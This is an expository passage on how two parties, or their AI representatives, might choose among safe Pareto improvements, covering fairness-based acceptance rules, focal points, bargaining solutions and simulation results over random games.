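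Suppose the first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is fair. They can still settle on (10, 11). The second agent gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by accepting the first agent's idea of fairness, and the first agent gets 10, less than the 11 it would have got by accepting the second's, so neither has gained by holding out. Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent may accept a bargain it thinks unfair if both sides do worse than in the bargain it thinks fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

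When a player can only accept or refuse an offer, it can apply the principle by accepting at random. The probability of acceptance has to be low enough that the other side would have done better, on average, by making a fair offer. Suppose Bobbesia thinks that (1, 1) is the fair replacement for war and Aliceland demands (2, 0). Aliceland's expected gain is 5/16 if Bobbesia accepts and nothing if Bobbesia refuses, since the default then stands. The fair SPI would have given Aliceland 4/16. If Bobbesia accepts with probability a, the unfair demand is unprofitable when

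a × 5/16 < 4/16,

so Bobbesia must accept less than 4/5 of the time.

Bobbesia can work this out without knowing the chance of war, because only the ratio of Aliceland's gains matters. When there would have been war, (2, 0) improves Aliceland's payoff by 5 and (1, 1) improves it by 4. If war were less bad, Bobbesia would have to refuse more often. For example, if war gave each country a payoff of -1/2, Aliceland would gain 5/2 from the unfair replacement and 3/2 from the fair one, so Bobbesia would have to accept less than 3/5 of the time.

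If Aliceland knows the rule and only wants the best deal it can get, it asks for (1, 1), Bobbesia accepts, and the rule does no harm. If Aliceland demands (2, 0) anyway, about a fifth of the benefit is lost. With an acceptance rate just below 4/5, slightly more than one in five of the wars that would have happened by default still happen, so the chance of war is a little over 1/80 instead of zero. Bobbesia's expected gain falls from 3/16 to just under 3/20, and the countries' total gain falls from 1/2 to just under 2/5.

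Aliceland might make the demand because it believes that (2, 0) is fair. The countries then lose part of the benefit whichever of them makes the offer. If Bobbesia offers (1, 1), it gains 4 from each war avoided, but Aliceland thinks Bobbesia should gain only 3. Following the same rule, Aliceland accepts less than 3/4 of the time, and the chance of war is a little over 1/64.

Bobbesia must also bind itself to the result of the lottery. If the lottery comes up "refuse" and both commissions have demanded the desert, Bobbesia gets −3 when it could still have had 0. Both countries would then like to make another deal. But if Aliceland expects (1, 1) to replace the wars that Bobbesia refuses to settle, it again gains by making an unfair demand. With acceptance at 4/5, Aliceland would gain 4/5 × 5 + 1/5 × 4 = 4.8 from each would-be war, compared with 4 from a fair offer. The rule only deters unfair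 demands if some wars go ahead, so the players must give up a safe improvement that both would want.

Bobbesia also needs a view of what is fair before it can decide how often to refuse. In the Demand Game, the two countries are in the same position, so (1, 1) is an easy choice. When the players' positions differ, they may disagree about which SPI is fair, and random acceptance limits the damage from that disagreement without settling it.

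## Focal points as a way to choose

Players who disagree about what is fair may still be able to predict which SPI the other side will name. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without communicating because one option, which he called a focal point, stands out to all of them. In one of his informal experiments, people named heads or tails and succeeded only if their answers matched. According to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), 36 of the 42 participants chose heads. A random pair of them would have matched about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time if everyone had chosen at random.

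Schelling thought that focal points could also settle conflicts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, retell his example of two army commanders who want to stop their advance without a costly battle. A river may strike both as the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one army with less territory. That army's commander accepts the river because he expects the other to stop there and nowhere else. In Schelling's view, rational players can accept the smaller share when the focal point assigns it to them.

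The commanders face a harder problem than Schelling's participants did when choosing heads or tails. When both options are equally good, a player only has to guess which one the other has noticed. A commander must also guess whether the other will follow the clue even if it leaves him worse off. The commander who does worse if they choose the river has a reason to look for a different landmark, and the other may expect this.

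### Symmetric games and symmetric SPIs

Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the idea to SPIs, suggesting that the players of a symmetric game may naturally choose a symmetric SPI. The Demand Game is symmetric because swapping the two countries leaves its payoff table unchanged. Swapping them also leaves the even SPI unchanged, but it turns the annexation SPI into one that favours Bobbesia. A country that looks for symmetry will therefore name the even SPI.

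But symmetry can leave several options. The countries could replace war with (1, 1), or they could toss a fair coin for the desert, which gives (2, 0) or (0, 2). Both SPIs are symmetric and give each country an expected payoff of 1 when there would have been war. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention both kinds of replacement when they introduce their token games. There are also infinitely many mixtures, since a lottery could produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) with probability x each and (1, 1) otherwise, for any x up to 1/2.

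The countries have no conflict of interest here, but they still have to name the same SPI. If each chose at random between (1, 1) and the coin toss, they would still fight half of the wars. They would probably do better, because (1, 1) is simpler and doesn't need a coin that both sides trust. If they matched as often as the people in Schelling's experiment, they would avoid about three quarters of the wars. If they could talk, a single message would be enough, since neither has a reason to resist the other's suggestion.

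Asymmetric games are harder. Suppose that the desert is worth 4 to Aliceland and 2 to Bobbesia, that both yielding gives (2, 1), and that war still costs each country 3. No swap leaves this game unchanged, so it has no symmetric SPI. At least three replacements for war have something to recommend them:

| Replacement for war | Payoffs | Why it might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 2, 1 | Each gets half of what the desert is worth to it |
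| A lottery that gives Aliceland the desert one time in three | 4/3, 4/3 | The payoffs are equal |
| Aliceland annexes the desert | 4, 0 | The total is highest |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, and the countries rank them in opposite orders. Equal payoffs are also a less natural choice than they seem, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number changes which outcomes have equal payoffs but, in the theory, doesn't change the game. If Aliceland lost 6 from war instead of 3, each of its payoffs would be twice Bobbesia's. The game would then be symmetric after rescaling, and the symmetric choice would be (2, 1). Someone who compared the raw payoffs would still choose (4/3, 4/3).

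Experiments have produced the same kind of disagreement. Isoni and colleagues describe a series of studies by Alvin Roth and others in which two people bargained over 100 lottery points. Each point gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Players were particularly likely to split the points equally when each knew only their own prize. When both knew the two prizes, they often equalised their expected winnings instead.

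Isoni and colleagues also report a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, in which two players divided £10 earned by pooling four aces. Each player named a demand, and both received their demands if the total was no more than £10. When each had contributed two aces, 95% of players demanded £5. When one had contributed three aces and the other one, only about half of the players demanded £5. Of those with three aces, 12% demanded £7.50 and 24% demanded £6, which looks like a compromise between £5 and £7.50.

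Compromises of this sort can succeed when players demand sums of money. If one player demands £6 and the other demands £2.50, both get paid and only £1.50 is wasted. The renegotiation programs described earlier work only if the replacements are identical. If each country gives up something but they choose different compromises, they still go to war. Bargaining theory has rules that pick a single outcome even in asymmetric games, but the players must then agree on a rule.

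### When the names change

Which outcome stands out can depend on what the actions are called. Of the three outcomes that could replace war with payoffs of (1, 1), Oesterheld and Conitzer use the one in which both leaders demand the desert. This seems natural because "Demand with Leader" looks like the counterpart of "Demand with Military". If the unarmed demand were called "hold a summit", the link would be weaker, and both countries yielding might seem just as obvious a replacement, even though the payoffs would be the same.

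Descriptions can also favour one side. Suppose a river divides the desert, with three quarters of it on Aliceland's side. A border along the river would give Aliceland 3/2 and Bobbesia 1/2. The payoff table is still symmetric, which makes (1, 1) focal, but on the map the river is the focal border. Aliceland would therefore like both countries to use the map to choose, while Bobbesia would like them to use the table. Isoni and colleagues leave it to future research whether sophisticated players steer bargaining towards the cues that favour them.

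Two programmers working separately may have no shared names for their options. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that trained separately and have to cooperate at their first meeting. In one example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Without shared names for the levers, the agents cannot agree on one of the nine. If they choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The tenth lever is worse, but it is the only one with its reward, so both agents can identify it and get 0.9.

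By the same reasoning, an SPI that wastes a little of the benefit could be a better choice than one of many equally good SPIs that the players can't tell apart. But the accepting instruction from the previous section would rule it out because of the waste.

Looking for a unique option doesn't always work either. Another of the paper's examples has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents get 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before the second round. If they match by luck in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan earns 1/2 on average, but if one agent repeats and the other switches, they lose 1/2 on average.

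Treutlein and colleagues prove that agents can solve this problem with a shared tie-breaking function, which ranks the plans the same way for everyone. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with fixed random settings. They consider this unsatisfactory because the agents were supposed to manage without arbitrary prior agreements. They would rather let the designers share only high-level ideas, such as a preference for simple plans, though they admit that the line between these and implementation details is vague. "Choose a symmetric SPI" seems to be a high-level idea, but a rule for picking between (1, 1) and the coin toss is harder to classify.

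The agents in these examples always get the same reward as each other. In the selection problem, each player also has a favourite.

### Experiments with unequal payoffs

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether focal points still help people coordinate when their interests conflict slightly. Players chose between two divisions of money, labelled X and Y, and were paid only if they chose the same one. When both divisions gave each player $5, 76% of players chose X. In the other versions, one division gave more to the first player and the other gave more to the second.

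In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran a similar experiment with the labels A and B to see whether people coordinate better when more money is at stake. The participants were 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each played one version of the game once, with 48 students per version. The table shows the chance that two players picked at random from the same version would match. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

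| Study | Payoffs for matching | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 each | 64% |
| | $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| | $5 and $6 | 46% |
| | $5 and $10 | 47% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 each | 75% |
| | £5 each | 72% |
| | £15 each | 96% |
| | £0.50 and £0.60 | 50% |
| | £5 and £6 | 50% |
| | £15 and £18 | 50% |

A difference of ten cents made the label useless. In the $5.10 version, players tended to name the option that was better for the other person. Those who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did, so greed doesn't explain the result. Two people who both favour the other fail to match, as do two people who both insist on their own favourite. With larger differences, most players chose their own favourite. Two countries whose programs need identical replacements can therefore also fail through generosity, if Aliceland names (0, 2) and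 Bobbesia names (2, 0).

Higher stakes helped players coordinate when the payoffs were equal and made no difference when they weren't. This may be because people use a label as a tie-breaker when the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one option, and otherwise think about the money. A player who expects the other to go for the larger sum will give way, but the other may reason the same way, in which case both give way.

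Focal points did better when the game looked more like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed two players a grid with a base for each of them and discs worth money. Each player privately claimed discs, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. In some games each disc was nearer to one player's base, which suggested that players should take the disc closest to their own base. In others the discs were equally far from both bases. The table shows the share of the available money that players would earn on average in games with two discs.

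| Values of the two discs | No spatial cue | One disc nearer to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47% | 84% |
| £6 and £5 | 49% | 65% |
| £8 and £3 | 46% | 51% |
| £10 and £1 | 35% | 37% |

The cue still helped when one disc was worth slightly more than the other, but its effect shrank as the difference grew and had almost disappeared when the discs were worth £10 and £1.

In these games, the player who gives way also gets less than the other, so either the conflict of interest or the inequality could be the obstacle to coordination. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two with a game in which the same player gets more than the other whichever option they coordinate on. Players agreed more often in this game than in those with a conflict of interest, even when one got 17 and the other 4. The paper concludes that conflict of interest is the main barrier.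 An SPI that gives nearly everything to one side may therefore be easy to coordinate on if there is no rival SPI that the other side prefers.

The 2025 study of team reasoning used the same grid with 100 participants, but changed the rule so that if both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc. Claiming every disc therefore never earned a player less than claiming fewer. Yet in 20 of the 24 games, at most half of the players claimed everything, and most of the others claimed their share of a division that was efficient and as equal as possible. This rule resembles renegotiation, which can succeed for one default outcome and fail for another.

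The games with two unequal discs or two unequal divisions had no equal option, whereas the Demand Game has (1, 1). A 2014 experiment by Jackson and Xing, which Isoni and colleagues include in their survey, is closer to the Demand Game. Players from the United States and India chose among three colours. Two colours each favoured a different player, and the third gave both players the same intermediate amount. When the experimenters didn't highlight any colour, players chose the equal option more often than either unequal one. This supports Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion for symmetric games. When the experimenters drew attention to one of the unequal options, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the cue, so two sides with different backgrounds may respond differently to the same cue.

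Communication makes coordination much easier. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, also in the survey, two players who coordinated got either 600 and 200 points or 200 and 600. They reached the first player's favourite outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second player couldn't see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. If one parliament publishes its program first, that alone may make its favourite SPI focal.

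When both sides can make proposals, they care less about labels. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players on the grid see each other's claims and change their own for 90 seconds. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they looked for the least unequal of the efficient divisions. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions tied as least unequal, and then they influenced who got the larger share.

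Language models have similarly mixed success. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models repeatedly played a game in which both players want to match but prefer different options. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose opposing options in the first round, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated better from the start. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues paired two open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with recorded human choices in a version of the disc game. Both models earned about 28.5 on average, but the human side earned 32 with the larger model and only 19 with the smaller one. More reasoning did not improve the results.

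### What a failed match costs

These rates of coordination are more or less useful depending on what happens when the players name different SPIs. Suppose war has probability 1/16 by default, as before, and the countries name the same efficient SPI half the time. With renegotiation programs, a mismatch leaves the default in place, so the chance of war falls to 1/32 and each country's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 7/8. Even the 38% rate in the $5.10 game would be better than never trying.

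Under the strict instruction, by contrast, both armies march whenever the programs differ. Each country then gets 1 on average when the programs match and −3 when they don't, so its expected payoff is −1. The programs would have to match more than 15/16 of the time (about 94%) for the countries to do better than the default. In the experiments above, players reached this rate only when each had £15 at stake and they had no conflict of interest, or when one player could send a message.

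When the countries would otherwise have gone to war, each gains 5 from its favourite efficient SPI and 3 from the other's favourite. Their interests conflict more than the players' did in the game with discs worth £6 and £5, but less than in the one with discs worth £8 and £3. If the countries did about as well as the players who had a spatial cue in those games, they would keep between half and two thirds of the total gain from an SPI.

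Such estimates are rough. The experiments mostly used students who played for small sums and knew exactly what they would get if they failed to match. Players choosing an SPI may not know how likely the default is to go badly or how much the other side expects to gain, which could make coordination harder. In a 2019 experiment described by Isoni and colleagues, players who knew only their own values for the discs claimed the nearer disc less often than players in the corresponding game with a known conflict of interest.

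Most of the experiments also made each player commit to one option without seeing the other's choice, whereas a program can respond to the program it meets. Suppose each country must name either (2, 0) or (0, 2) as the replacement for war. In the randomised equilibrium, each names its favourite with probability 5/8 and they match 15/32 of the time, which is close to what Crawford and colleagues found. In the previous section, where a country could also accept whatever the other demanded, the equivalent figure was 15/16. The low match rates in the experiments are therefore weak evidence about players who are willing to accept the other's demand.

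## Choosing by a rule from bargaining theory

If both players accepted the same rule from bargaining theory, each could work out which SPI the rule selects and write that SPI into its program without communicating.

The standard rules agree in symmetric games but can disagree in asymmetric ones. In the Demand Game, for example, all three rules described below replace war with payoffs of (1, 1). *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains that every impartial rule treats the players of a symmetric game equally, provided they can toss a coin they both see.

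### Three rules and three different SPIs

Suppose two players may end up in a conflict that gives each of them 0, and every other default outcome is already on the Pareto frontier. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games, they can replace the conflict with any feasible outcome. The frontier consists of two line segments, one from (0, 4) to (4, 3) and one from (4, 3) to (6, 0). Let g₁ and g₂ be the players' gains in cases where there would have been a conflict. If the players fail to agree on a replacement, the default stands, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

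John Nash's 1950 rule maximises the product g₁ × g₂. On the first line, g₂ = 4 − g₁/4, and the product 4g₁ − g₁²/4 rises until g₁ = 4. On the second, g₂ = 9 − 3g₁/2, and the product 9g₁ − 3g₁²/2 falls as g₁ increases from 4. The Nash rule therefore selects the corner, (4, 3), where the product is 12.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each player should get the same fraction of the most it could gain. The maximums here are 6 and 4, so g₁/6 = g₂/4, or g₂ = 2g₁/3. This line crosses the second line where 2g₁/3 = 9 − 3g₁/2, which gives g₁ = 54/13 and g₂ = 36/13, or about (4.15, 2.77). Each player gets 9/13 of its maximum, about 69%.

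The egalitarian rule, which Kalai analysed in 1977, gives both players the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Setting g₁ = g₂ on the first line gives g₁ = 4 − g₁/4, so each player gains 3.2.

Each rule has a set of general conditions, or axioms, behind it. All three rules are efficient and impartial, meaning that they select a point on the frontier and don't depend on which player comes first. They differ on three further conditions:

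- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one player's payoffs does not change which outcome the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule did not select does not change its selection.
- Monotonicity: better options never leave a player with less.

| Rule | Gains in the example | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
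| Nash | 4, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.15, 2.77 | Yes | No | Weaker form only |
| Egalitarian | 3.2, 3.2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that is efficient, impartial, scale-invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the last condition and replaced it with a form of monotonicity. For two players, only one rule satisfies this new set of conditions too.

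These conditions matter for SPIs because the players may dispute which SPIs are available. Suppose Player 2 argues that no SPI worth more than 5 to Player 1 would work in practice. If Player 1 agrees, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (3.81, 3.05) instead of (4.15, 2.77), although the old choice is still available. Conversely, Player 1 could benefit by finding a new SPI worth (8, 0). The rule would then select (4.8, 2.4), so the added option would make Player 2 worse off. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as monotonic, but this example shows that it is monotonic only in a restricted sense. An added option is guaranteed not to hurt a player only if it leaves the other player's maximum unchanged.

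Of the three rules, Player 1 does best under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and worst under the egalitarian rule, while Player 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Each player can therefore cite a respectable principle to argue for the rule that favors it.

Arguing about rules may still be better than arguing about SPIs directly. If the players can demand any efficient SPI, Player 1 will ask for (6, 0) and Player 2 for (0, 4). Accepting the other's demand gains a player nothing, so insisting is never worse. This changes if each player can only insist on its favourite of the three rules or accept the other's. If both are willing to accept, they use the Nash rule, and if both insist, the conflict stands. Player 1 then does better by insisting only if it thinks the chance that Player 2 insists is below about 4.6%. For Player 2, the threshold is about 6.7%. The thresholds are low because each player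 would gain little from getting its favourite rule compared with what it would lose if both insisted.

This works only if the players limit themselves to a few rules. Player 1 could propose maximising g₁³ × g₂, which selects (4.5, 2.25), and a higher power of g₁ would favour Player 1 even more. Player 2 can object that such a rule is not impartial, but cannot make a similar objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

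### When the rules need probabilities

The players in this example don't need to know how likely the conflict is. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are scale-invariant, so they still select the same replacement if each player multiplies its gains by the probability of conflict, even if the two players use different probabilities.

The egalitarian rule is more sensitive to beliefs. Suppose Player 2 thinks the conflict is half as likely as Player 1 thinks it is. Equal expected gains then require g₂ = 2g₁, and the rule selects about (1.78, 3.56) instead of (3.2, 3.2). Player 2 therefore has a reason to claim that conflict is unlikely, whatever it believes.

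When the default has more than one inefficient outcome, the Nash rule's choice also depends on how likely each one is. Suppose the default may also end in a stand-off worth (4, 0). If conflict and stand-off are equally likely, the Nash rule replaces both with (4, 3). But if the stand-off is three times as likely as conflict, the rule requires a larger expected gain for Player 1 and a smaller one for Player 2, which the players can achieve by replacing the conflict with (4, 3) and the stand-off with (4⅔, 2).

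The players can get the same expected gains by replacing the conflict with (6, 0) and the stand-off with (4, 3). The Nash rule therefore doesn't determine a single SPI here, even for players who agree on the probabilities. If one player's program specifies the first of these SPIs and the other's specifies the second, the programs replace both the conflict and the stand-off differently, so the players get the default outcome.

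Bargaining rules need probabilities for the outcomes, which are as hard to agree on here as they were for players ranking SPIs that improve different outcomes. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply bargaining rules to randomly generated games by treating all outcomes that survive the removal of dominated actions as equally likely, which they call a "rough proxy" for the unknown distribution. This is reasonable for comparing types of SPI across many games, but players in a real dispute would have little reason to accept it. Equal weights also depend on how one describes the game, since splitting one action into two similar ones gives its outcomes twice the weight.

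Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that the choice of rule had little effect on the players' average gains. They compared the three rules above and the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total gain. For each game, they took the fraction of its maximum gain that each player received and averaged the two fractions. The largest difference between rules averaged 0.1 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the type of SPI.

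However, averaging over the two players hides much of what they would argue about. In the example with one conflict, the average fraction is about 71% under the Nash rule, 69% under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 67% under the egalitarian rule, but Player 1's fraction varies from 53% to 69%.

### Rules for the worst case

Players who want to avoid probabilities can compare SPIs by their worst case. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one such objective, maximising the smallest improvement across all players and outcomes. They say one can efficiently find the best SPI by this measure without any information about how likely the outcomes are.

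But this objective often doesn't settle which SPI to choose. An SPI can't improve an outcome that is already efficient, so if the default might lead to one, the smallest improvement is zero under every SPI. In the Demand Game, for example, the even SPI and the default both score zero. The players could instead count only the inefficient outcomes. In the Demand Game, they would then choose (1, 1), because it improves on war by 4 for each country, while (2, 0) improves on it by only 3 for Bobbesia.

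Even then, the worst case may determine only some of the replacements. In the example with a conflict and a stand-off, the largest equal gain for both players in the stand-off is 1.2 each, from replacing (4, 0) with (5.2, 1.2). Any replacement for the conflict that gives each player at least 1.2 leaves the smallest improvement unchanged, so the objective allows the inefficient (1.2, 1.2) as well as (4, 3).

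The players could break these ties by maximising the smallest improvement first, then the next smallest, and so on. This would replace the conflict with (3.2, 3.2) and the stand-off with (5.2, 1.2). The players can apply this rule without assigning probabilities to the outcomes, but they may miss a pair of replacements with better expected payoffs. If conflict and stand-off are equally likely, replacing them with (4, 3) and (4.4, 2.4) gives Player 1 the same expected gain as the rule does and Player 2 a larger one.

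Worst-case rules are also available for token games in which the players' own payoffs must keep the structure of the original game. In these games, every payoff v of player i becomes mᵢv + bᵢ, so choosing an SPI means choosing mᵢ and bᵢ for each player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The constraints ensure that no payoff falls and that the players can produce every new payoff. To maximise the smallest improvement, the program adds a variable α and the constraint

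α ≤ mᵢv + bᵢ − v

for every player i and each of that player's payoffs v in the reduced game. Since α can't exceed any of the improvements, making it as large as possible maximises the smallest one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method works in polynomial time for token games in which players can make side payments or can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. The objective can be the minimum of any manageable number of linear functions of the payoffs. This lets the players consider the worst outcome or expected values, and combine their results by a weighted sum or by taking the lower one. Each player can use its own beliefs.

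This range includes the egalitarian rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper had given an efficient method only for linear objectives, which include the utilitarian rule but generally not the egalitarian or Nash rules. The Nash product still does not have the right form, but players in Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games can maximise it without great difficulty by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their expected gains, which is a standard convex optimisation problem. The main obstacles to using these rules are therefore the beliefs and values the players must supply, rather than the computation.

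However, a best SPI may not exist. Suppose that Player 1's payoffs range from 0 to 4 and that the players can raise all of them towards 4 by replacing each payoff v with mv + 4(1 − m). The lowest payoff is then 4(1 − m), which is 2 when m = 1/2 and 3.96 when m = 1/100. A smaller m is always better for Player 1, but at m = 0 every outcome gives 4. Player 1 then no longer cares how the token game ends, so the game loses the structure that made the SPI safe. The worst-case payoff can therefore get arbitrarily close to 4 but cannot reach it.

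Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method detects such cases and produces a series of SPIs that approach the limit. That may be enough for one person choosing an SPI, but two players who name their SPIs separately must also agree on where to stop. If one program uses m = 1/100 and the other uses m = 1/1000, their SPIs will not match, even though the difference hardly matters. This problem does not arise in Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games, where the representatives act on payoffs that differ from the real ones, so the real payoffs can all be equal.

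### Different ideas of a fair rule

The worst-case rules and the egalitarian rule also require comparing one player's gain with the other's. The choice of units determines which gains are equal, as it does for payoffs. If someone doubles all of Player 2's payoffs in the one-conflict example, the egalitarian rule gives each player 4.5, which is (4.5, 2.25) in the old units instead of (3.2, 3.2). If the payoffs are sums of money, the players may be willing to compare them directly. If the payoffs represent how much each side cares about territory or lives, the players need a common scale, and each will prefer one that makes its own gains look small.

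The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid this problem, but that does not make them fairer. Someone who thinks the players' gains are comparable may see no reason to ignore the comparison. Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when players hold different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit them all. In their example, two players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian rule selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule selects a coin toss between them, which gives (3, 1.5) on average.

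These rules exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues point out, for example, that no impartial rule would select (1, 11) over (15, 10). But reasonable rules may still select different outcomes from those that remain, so players who sincerely want a fair outcome can fail to agree.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents in a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game and in a game where agents collect coins on a grid. Some agents used the utilitarian rule and others used a rule that also penalised inequality. When the experimenters paired agents that had trained separately, those with the same rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different rules did much worse. In the coin game, agents sometimes classified moves that followed the other rule as cheating and punished them. A program that implements SPIs could make the same mistake if it treated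 any unfamiliar proposal as an attempt to exploit it.

Stastny and colleagues found that flexible agents did better. They gave each agent a set of rules and had it pick again at random when its partner seemed to be following a different rule. Agents then failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules follows its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. Players who accept any efficient SPI face the same risk of exploitation, although when players choose by rules, the other side can only push for something that an acceptable rule supports.

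One reply is that the players could fix a convention early, ideally before they know which rule will favour them, and use it in every later dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a related argument about their own proposal, in which each player announces a set of acceptable improvements and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. They argue that choosing this rule is like agreeing on a programming language and involves no conflict of interest. A player who had planned on a different rule could adopt the other side's and adjust its own set to secure the same outcome.

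A convention would help, but besides naming a rule, it would have to settle which SPIs count as available, how to compare the players' gains if the rule requires it, and whose probabilities to use. Stastny and colleagues note that players may disagree about beliefs as well as about fairness, and a shared fairness rule would not resolve the disagreement about beliefs. They also consider companies that train their systems separately and deploy them without coordinating. Such companies may have no occasion to agree on a convention.

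The comparison with a programming language also has a limit. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players are indifferent between rules because they can decide which improvements to leave out of their sets. Suppose the convention is the egalitarian rule, which selects (3.2, 3.2) if both players accept every SPI. Player 1 can announce that it accepts only SPIs worth at least 4 to it. If Player 2 still accepts everything, the rule selects (4, 3). If Player 2 instead accepts only SPIs worth at least 3.2 to it, the sets do not overlap, so the conflict remains. The convention gives the egalitarian result only if the players also agree not to withhold options, and their interests conflict on that point too.

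## How often the choice is contested in random games

The Demand Game and the other examples so far illustrate particular conflicts over SPIs, so they cannot show how common such conflicts are. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for the selection problem in games that nobody designed. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, 350,000 in all, and drew every payoff independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each game, they deleted the dominated actions and searched for eight kinds of SPI, which belong to three families:

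- Fixed agreements: the players commit to one result, possibly a lottery, that is at least as good for both as every possible default outcome.
- Changed instructions: the players restrict their representatives' actions and change their payoffs, as in the Demand Game. In one variant, they can also copy an action, so that the representatives can treat the copies as different actions with different payoffs.
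- Token games: the players' own payoffs must keep the structure of the original game. In one variant, the players can also "burn" (destroy) some of their own payoff.

Each family also has a variant with payments, in which one player can transfer payoff to the other without loss or limit.

### Payments make SPIs more common

The table shows the percentage of games with an SPI of each kind, and how those games divide into three groups. The average gain is the mean of the largest total gain available to the two players in each game, counting games with no SPI as zero. It again weights all possible default outcomes equally.

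| Kind of SPI | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Only one player can gain | Both gain, same favourite | Both gain, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Fixed agreement, payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0 | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Changed instructions, copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
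| Changed instructions, payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0 | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Token games with payments offer an SPI in nearly half of the games, five times as often as token games without payments, and the average gain over all games is more than three times as large. The average rises mainly because more games have an SPI. Among games with an SPI, the average gain falls from about 0.51 to about 0.33, since many of the additional SPIs are small.

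Sauerberg and Oesterheld count a game as a genuine bargaining problem only if both players can gain from some SPI and they have different favourites, as in the last column. By this standard, the choice is uncontested in most games that have an SPI from token games with payments, because only one player can gain in 71% of them. But this doesn't make these SPIs easy to adopt, because the other player has no reason to agree, as in Asymmetric Chicken.

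Payments increase the number of contested games in every family. The largest increase is with changed instructions, from 759 of the 350,000 games to 25,995. Some of the newly contested games had no SPI without payments, but others had one that both players liked best. At least a quarter of the games with such a shared favourite become contested once payments are possible.

Burning makes commitments more powerful but creates few additional disputes. In the experiment, it added 24 contested games to the 11,084 that token games already had. Burning helps when the available results give one player payoffs too high to fit the structure of the token game, since that player can destroy the excess. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no SPI from an ordinary token game, burning can provide an SPI for only one of the players.

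### How much the players would be arguing over

For the contested games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measure how much of its largest possible gain each player keeps under the other player's favourite SPI and under the Nash solution. They average both figures over the two players.

| Kind of SPI | Kept at the other's favourite | Kept at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | 14% | 67% |
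| Fixed agreement, payments | 10% | 55% |
| Changed instructions | 46% | 82% |
| Changed instructions, copied actions | 75% | 92% |
| Changed instructions, payments | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game, burning | 14% | 68% |
| Token game, payments | 9% | 62% |

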